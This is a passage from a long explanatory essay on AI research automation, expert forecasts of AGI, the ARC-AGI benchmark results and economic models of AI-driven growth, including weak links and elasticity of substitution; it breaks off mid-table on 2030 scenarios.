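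The best available estimates are just above the borderline. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio of *λ* to *β* are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates use limited data from a period when people did the research.

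### Feedback across the whole economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to an economy in which several sectors do research and advances in one speed up research in others. Better AI software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips let companies run more AI. They also include a loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when no single sector could produce explosive growth alone.

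A made-up example shows why the connections between sectors matter. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.7 percent improvement in software and 0.4 percent in chips, and that every 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.7 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. Progress in software alone would fade out, because each round would be only 0.7 times as large as the one before. But if both sectors improved by 1 percent, each would gain a further 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, and each later round would also be larger than the last.

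In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI has fully automated software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The economists set the other values to match recent trends in AI progress. The 5 percent figure is modest, but full automation of software research is a large assumption. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI was completing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, and the last quarter may be much harder to automate than the first. The simulation estimates what could follow full automation, but does not predict when full automation will happen.

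Davidson and colleagues also consider weak links within research. Their result still holds if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Nobody has good data on whether it will, because companies have not yet automated the hardest tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the automation of AI research without assuming full automation. In the model, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also produce more research per chip on the tasks it can already do. Neither improvement can make up for the other. A company with unlimited copies of a mediocre AI researcher still lacks someone for the hardest problems, while a brilliant AI that needs all the company's chips to run a single copy adds only one researcher.

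Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is gaining the ability to do more tasks. On a scale where anything above 1 is fast enough for an explosion, growth in capability scores 3.45 and growth in efficiency scores 1.07, but both 95 percent intervals extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary the uncertain values. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could raise or lower the 49 percent figure substantially.

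### Scarce compute and research that takes time

The most common objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month and its staff already propose 300. Ten times as many researchers could propose 3,000, but the laboratory could still run only 100. It would make faster progress by choosing better experiments, but probably not ten times faster.

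The strength of this objection depends on whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, as many algorithms have. But scaling laws already let researchers predict some results from small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so. In some situations, AI is also better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work, which would save compute now used on ideas that fail. The companies have data that could settle the question but have not published enough of it.

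A very large workforce also brings diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it now employs. But many of them would try the same ideas, and some steps have to wait for the results of others. If *λ* is 0.5, a workforce 1,000 times as large does research only about 32 times as fast. That would still be a large speed-up, so duplicated effort is mainly an argument against the most extreme forecasts.

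Some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many researchers work on it. Ord emphasises the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. A large training run can take three months or more. If every new system needed three months, there could be only four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast, since doubling with each generation would mean a sixteenfold improvement in a year. But a true singularity, where the curve becomes vertical, requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero.

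Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model with more reinforcement learning instead of starting again, and better algorithms can speed up training. Ord also shows that progress can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity, which the usual formula rules out in advance. For instance, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of *A*, efficiency eventually outgrows any exponential curve but stays finite at every date.

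## What the cases share, and how far researchers think they extend

Models of self-accelerating research assume that the methods behind past successes will also work on the remaining problems.

| Case | Year | What the system learned from | Role of scale | Could success be scored? | Time to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 2007 | Sensor data, with many fixes by engineers | Moderate | Only over millions of miles | 13 years to the first public driverless taxis |
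| AlexNet | 2012 | 1.2 million labelled pictures | Large | Yes | About 4 years, in photo search and similar products |
| CheXNet | 2017 | 100,000 labelled X-rays | Small | Yes for reading scans, no for the rest of the job | About 9 years for half of US radiologists to use some AI |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Games against itself | Large | Yes | Little direct use outside games |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Known protein structures | Small | Yes | Under 5 years, in biology laboratories |
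| GPT-3 | 2020 | The next token in ordinary text | Large | Yes for prediction, partly for usefulness | About 5 years to reach half the population, as chat assistants |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Answers and proofs that software can check | Large | Yes | About a year, inside chat assistants |
| Coding agents | 2025 | Programs that must pass tests | Large | Partly | 16 months to write most of Anthropic's code |

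"Wide use" means something different in each row, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Most of these systems used a general learning method instead of rules or features that specialists had designed. Most also improved with more computing power, and nearly all worked on tasks with a clear score. Driving, where success was hardest to score, took the longest.

Scale mattered less consistently. AlphaFold 2 ran on modest hardware, and its designers built a lot of biological knowledge into it. For InstructGPT, human feedback mattered more than a hundredfold difference in model size. These cases don't fit the summary that more computing power wins.

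Recent results have spread faster than older ones, but this may be because they reach customers as software, while a driverless taxi needs a car, a depot and a permit. This gives some reason to expect quick adoption in office work and much less reason to expect it in construction or nursing.

### What a list of successes leaves out

These cases are famous because they worked. If researchers try a learning method on 40 problems and it succeeds on eight, its success rate is 20 percent, but someone who reads only about the eight successes could conclude that it never fails.

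A history like this could omit disappointments such as IBM's Watson. Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then promoted it as a tool for choosing cancer treatments. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on its version before shelving it, and IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022. Engineers had built much of Watson by hand, so its failure is weak evidence about general learning methods. But it is a reminder that success in a public contest often doesn't lead to a useful product.

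Targets chosen in advance partly address the concern that the successes were selected after the fact. ImageNet and the protein contest CASP had fixed rules and published failures along with successes. The Riemann hypothesis is another such target. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that one could suspect AI of solving only famous problems that happened to suit it, until it solved the one people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. This is a good answer to the concern about selection within mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI will do as well in fields where nobody can check the answers.

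Researchers have misjudged a warning sign before. In the 1950s and 1960s, some believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the principles of all intelligent behaviour. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, compares the Riemann proof to that match. He stresses how much the proof depended on Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Lean's library of mathematics, which has no equivalent in medicine or business. His point about the library is a good one, but the comparison with Deep Blue goes too far, because Claude models also write software and draft reports.

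Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine smarter than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years and another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, so a majority expected it by 2022.

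Some of the most quoted blunders are doubtful. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage.

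The boom of the early 1980s involved expert systems, programs that apply rules based on specialists' knowledge. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and DuPont had 100 in use. But the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their writers hadn't foreseen, and investment collapsed late in the decade. Muehlhauser found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, so the familiar complaint that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI rests mostly on predictions made before then.

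These missed predictions are a strong reason to distrust forecast dates, including those based on Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but they are weaker evidence against today's methods. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the techniques of the 1970s didn't seem to work on larger and more complicated problems, whereas neural networks have mostly improved as people made them larger.

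People can also extrapolate wrongly from a smooth curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how, in the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one takes over each time. This happened in AI when reinforcement learning produced large gains while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, but another method may not be ready the next time one slows down.

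### Researchers who expect present methods to be enough

The leaders of several AI companies think current methods will soon produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects many of their statements. Sam Altman wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

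Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, had not arrived by early December 2026. Models had proved theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which meets part of his description. But even the best model failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. His forecast has a year left, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since he made it than they did before.

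Optimists' shorter-term forecasts have often been right about the direction and wrong about the date. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, the figure at his own company, Anthropic, was "more than 80 percent", and Anthropic was surely ahead of most employers. *2025 in AI predictions* scores several other forecasts. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but AI solved one in 2026.

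Some executives say that AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, so nobody can show that they are wrong. Their statements are of little use for forecasting growth because growth depends on which jobs AI can do.

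### Researchers who think something is missing

Yann LeCun, who built the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he described the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen after an action. Such a system could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

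Yann LeCun still held this view in October. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He said a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Waymo's experience supports his point that machines need much more practice, though the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move.

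One of LeCun's earlier predictions failed. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chat assistants could soon correctly say that it does. General language models can now control robots with some success, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they understand almost nothing about the physical world. But these models also train on images, so their success doesn't show that text is enough, and they still can't load a dishwasher reliably. LeCun's main forecast, that the next breakthrough will come from world models, hasn't had a proper test.

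Richard Sutton objects that language models learn from what people have written, whereas animals learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, predicted that "experience will become the dominant medium of improvement". Later that year, Sutton said he expected systems that learn continually from their own actions to overtake language models, and he saw this as another case of the bitter lesson.

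The forecast has been partly right, since reinforcement learning, which is practice of this kind, produced much of the progress between 2024 and 2026. But developers applied it to language models that had already learned from human text, and those hybrids still perform best. Ordinary products also still lack the kind of learning Sutton most wants. An agent that makes a mistake at work can write itself a note, but its parameters usually stay the same until the developer retrains it.

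Ilya Sutskever, the co-creator of AlexNet and a co-founder of OpenAI, was once among the strongest believers in scale. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks that models generalise much worse than people. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most employers would rather hire that one. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

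Sutskever's record is mixed. In December 2024 he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end because there is only one internet, but OpenAI's losses from pretraining fell unusually fast in 2026. However, Jared Kaplan now calls better algorithms the main source of growth in capabilities, roughly as one would expect in an age of research. Sutskever could therefore be right that new ideas matter more than larger training runs but wrong that those ideas will take long to find, particularly if AI helps to find them.

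### ARC-AGI, a test designed to resist memorisation

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, has designed a series of tests based on his doubts. He argues that a high score on most benchmarks may reflect what a system has memorised, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn something new efficiently. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises his view that the focus on ever-larger models blurred this distinction. He wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

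The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, uses grids of coloured squares. A solver might see three pairs of grids in which the second grid is the same as the first, except that every enclosed area is yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. Each task has a different rule, so remembering the answers to earlier tasks is little help.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
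|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with harder combinations of rules | Under 5% (early reasoning models) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

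Larger pretrained models made slow progress on the first version. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, and the much larger GPT-4.5 scored about 10 percent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet was right that pretraining alone would not solve the test, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning solved it within months of being introduced.

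The third version has 135 game-like environments. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player takes. People can solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that the leading models scored below 1 percent in spring 2026. According to Semafor, Chollet thought at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. He had expected models to master the test in about a year, or faster if companies trained specifically for it.

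It took about six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports two scores, one for each scaffold used. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models and let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own scaffold, which also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

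Many people compared the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) explains in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol had used the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent in that scaffold. That is still eight times Sol's score and more than twice the 30.2 percent that Claude Opus 5 scored. The article's title goes too far, because OpenAI's scaffold let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning, and the model still had to work out each game. But memory matters a lot. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's scaffold, far more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the standard one.

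ARC Prize had also wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. In OpenAI's scaffold, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. But Astra was much more expensive. At the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers, one attempt at each of the 135 games would cost at most about $2,400, including bonuses, while Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for only some of them.

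Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. This is one of the clearest changes of view in 2026, and is persuasive because he had said beforehand what would change his mind. ARC Prize still doesn't consider Astra AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, while a new employee has to cope with customers who change their minds and goals that nobody has written down.

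### Marcus on symbols and reliability

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of logic and ordinary programming. He thinks that without them, systems will keep making things up and failing in unfamiliar situations. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published nine months before ChatGPT, has been a poor forecast of capabilities. His 2024 prediction that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere has held up well, since the largest gains of 2026 came in mathematics and programming.

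While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of each control. When allowed to run code in a maze game with guards, it also wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", though Marcus wants to know how robust the ability is. The episode supports his view that symbols are useful, but it counts against the stronger view that engineers have to build them in, because Astra wrote these itself.

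Marcus also made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and writing a Pulitzer-standard book with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91 percent confident to expect to come out ahead.

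In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. At least two now look close. One is to translate 20 mathematical papers from different areas into a form that software can check, and AI has since produced Lean proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. The other is the video-game task, which looks close because of Astra's results. The judges have not ruled on either. To win, Brundage would also need AI to succeed at several tasks with no automatic score, such as writing books and screenplays.

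In March 2025 another sceptic, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, mocked predictions that AI would soon do everyone's job. The discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Litt conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Marcus would say that a sceptic was always most likely to lose a bet on mathematics. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results without describing its procedure or its failure rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the method would work in other fields.

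### Researchers who expect slow change from capable AI

Andrej Karpathy bases his forecast of 2 percent growth on computers and smartphones, which changed a great deal but produced no visible jump in output because people adopted them gradually. In October 2025 he said that AGI was about a decade away and that useful agents would take a decade to develop rather than a year.

He soon revised part of this. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 percent of it to agents in December. His growth forecast has held so far, since AI hasn't pushed US growth anywhere near 10 percent, but one year is little evidence for a long-run forecast.

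The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and write that viewing AI this way "is not to understate its impact". They separate the invention of a method from the products built on it and from people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

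They also warn against measuring AI use by counting users. In 2024 about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slow arrival of driverless taxis and the flat pay of Danish chatbot users fit their forecast, but the speed at which programmers handed their work to agents does not. If AI can redesign a company's procedures as well as carry them out, the history of electric motors may be a poor guide, but no case so far shows AI doing that across a large traditional business.

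Fisher and Severini argue that the whole dispute over whether AI will transform society is more about history than about technology. This describes Amodei and Narayanan well, since they could agree on every benchmark and still disagree about the next 20 years. It describes Chollet and LeCun much less well, because their claims are about what particular methods can learn, and experiments have already changed Chollet's forecast.

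### Surveys of researchers

Individual experts may be famous because their views are unusual, so surveys are a useful check. The most quoted figure comes from a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds were academics.

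The wording makes this result hard to interpret. In 2025 "current approaches" might have meant pretraining alone or also the reinforcement learning behind o1. Someone who expected AGI within five years through one or two new ideas would also have answered "unlikely". The survey is good evidence that most researchers didn't expect scale to be enough for AGI, but weak evidence that they thought AGI was far off.

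In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

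Other respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had not worked out a consistent view. Neither date deserves much weight in economic forecasts, though the one for occupations might seem more relevant.

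The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In its first results, from late 2025, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and complete years of research in days or weeks. The average expert gave a 28 percent chance to a slow scenario, in which AI would remain a useful assistant.

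All these results predate the proofs of 2026, GPT-6 Astra and the recent growth in time horizons. The panel also gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026. One early result can't show that a probability was wrong, but the panel plans to keep forecasting, so later rounds should show whether experts in general have moved their dates as Chollet did.

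## From capable machines to economic growth

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents forecast the US economy under several scenarios for AI progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights that disagreement about capabilities accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts; the rest remains when everyone assumes the same AI capabilities.

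Economists usually predict how machines' capabilities will affect growth by treating the economy as a list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or loading a lorry. They estimate which tasks machines will do more cheaply and how much those savings will raise total output. They disagree most about how much the tasks left to people would limit growth.

### Adding up the savings

If businesses spend 5 percent of their money on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 1 percent more with the same resources. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied this rule to AI as a whole by multiplying four numbers:

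0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of those within ten years. Early trials of chat assistants suggested a labour saving of 27 percent, and labour makes up about 57 percent of the tasks' cost. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7 percent over the decade.

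*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. If AI affects 60 percent of tasks, is profitable to use in half of those and saves 40 percent of the labour, the formula gives 6.8 percent over the decade. None of these inputs is more than about three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them, so the results differ by much more.

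Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His 23 percent comes from a study of image-recognition systems, and AI models have improved a great deal since the trials behind his 27 percent. His view of adoption is better supported. In August he told Fortune (2026) that there is little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service has barely changed. Flat employment doesn't rule out wide use, though, because a call centre may use AI to help more customers with the same staff.

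This formula cannot produce epochal growth, whatever the inputs. If AI could do every task, every firm used it and the labour saving were 100 percent, productivity would rise by 57 percent in ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. Growth would then fall back, because the formula measures a one-time rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare such gains to those from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people who wanted electric light had it. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the extra machines that firms would build.

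### Workers that companies can build

A company that doubles its laptops without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. In a standard growth model, where labour receives 60 percent of income, doubling the economy's machines raises output by only about 32 percent. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is the main reason rich countries can't grow quickly just by investing more.

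Diminishing returns disappear if machines can do everything that workers do, because a company that doubles its machines also doubles its workforce. Suppose a set of computers and robots costs $100,000, replaces one worker completely and produces $40,000 of output a year after running costs. If the owners spend half of that on more sets, their stock grows by 20 percent a year, or 15 percent after allowing for wear. Output grows at the same rate without any new inventions. If the cost of a set halved, growth would rise to 35 percent. A human workforce can't grow this way, because it takes about 20 years to raise and educate a new worker.

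Machines that can do research would raise growth further. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" and others in which it lets capital "self-improve". Ideas matter because any number of factories can use the same one. A second factory needs its own building and machines, but it can use the first one's designs. An economy that doubles its machines, workers and researchers should therefore more than double its output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

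Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the fullest case that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it because a richer economy can build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could expand very fast, and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself produce a burst of growth. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth that fast. This makes such growth plausible, but not necessarily likely.

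These researchers have some historical support. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace. But they could copy methods that already worked elsewhere, which the richest economies can't do. Matt Clancy, Besiroglu's opponent in the debate, warned that an economic model's simplifications are more likely to matter the further it gets from the conditions it was designed for.

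Simulations of full automation give very fast growth. In one by Korinek and Suh, which Cunningham (2025) summarises, AI takes over all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18 percent a year. Wages eventually collapse because labour is no longer scarce. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that such results follow almost automatically once labour is removed from the formula for output. This is a fair criticism of the models as forecasts, since they assume full automation, which is the hardest part to achieve. The models are still useful for working out what full automation would mean, but not for judging how close to it an economy must get before growth takes off.

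### Weak links

Conversable Economist (2026) describes how Charles Jones uses the 1986 Challenger accident to illustrate weak links in the economy. The space shuttle broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather, even though thousands of other parts worked. Similarly, a builder with instant, perfect architectural plans still has to wait for planning permission and for concrete to set.

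The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily cheap tasks can take the place of expensive ones. At an elasticity of one half, if a task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the others. At this value, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. If a four-hour drive is half motorway and half town, an infinitely fast motorway still leaves two hours of driving. In the same way, if AI makes a share *s* of tasks free and the output of the other tasks stays fixed, total output is multiplied by

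1 / (1 − *s*)

The share is measured by how much the economy spends on each task. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply output by only 1.02. Making half of all tasks free would double output, and making nine tenths free would multiply it by ten. For an elasticity *σ* below 1, the general formula is

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Output multiple at elasticity 0.2 | At elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 0.8 |
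|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no limit even if only 2 percent of tasks become free. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the elasticity, which economists have not measured well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Jones gives an example in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

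The formula also shows how much automation it would take for the economy to grow 10 percent a year for 20 years. That growth would multiply output by 6.7, while the usual 2 percent a year would multiply it by 1.5, so AI has to supply a further factor of about 4.5. To do that, AI would have to make 31 percent of tasks free if the elasticity is 0.8, 78 percent if it is 0.5, and 99.8 percent if it is 0.2. Jones leans towards the higher percentages, and argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

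This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the output of the other tasks fixed. If AI made half of all tasks free and all the people and equipment behind them moved to the other half, output there would double, and total output would quadruple instead of doubling. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 78 percent would fall to 53 percent. But a redundant accountant can't immediately do a nurse's job, so the speed of retraining has a large effect on growth.

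Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a task-based model to important sectors of the US economy. They found that, within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation raises output mainly by moving tasks from workers to these faster-improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Yet growth stayed close to 2 percent a year over the past century as machines took over more tasks, which is consistent with strong weak links, meaning that the least productive tasks limit total output.

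One explanation is that spending moves away from whatever becomes cheap. American farms produce far more food per worker than they did in 1900, but people now spend a much smaller share of their budgets on food, so further progress in farming hardly affects total growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

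Even with weak links, forecasts for the coming decades vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where the improvement seen in computer chips spreads to everything. The blogger himself expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Double-digit growth is possible despite weak links, but it depends on automating the difficult tasks as well as the easy ones.

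Models with weaker bottlenecks give much lower thresholds. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13 percent of tasks across the economy, including research. But the model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which removes the bottlenecks that worry Jones. The column warns that the 13 percent figure depends on simplifying assumptions like this one.

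Growth also depends on the speed of automation, so a short burst of very fast growth needs much less automation than two decades of growth at the same rate. In Epoch AI's simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the simple formula with an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output by 43 percent. That is about 20 percent a year if the increase takes two years, but less than 2 percent a year if it takes 20.

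### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

Korinek and colleagues combined task savings, weak links and investment in a model of the US economy up to 2030. The model's scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks and how much it helps.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
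| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
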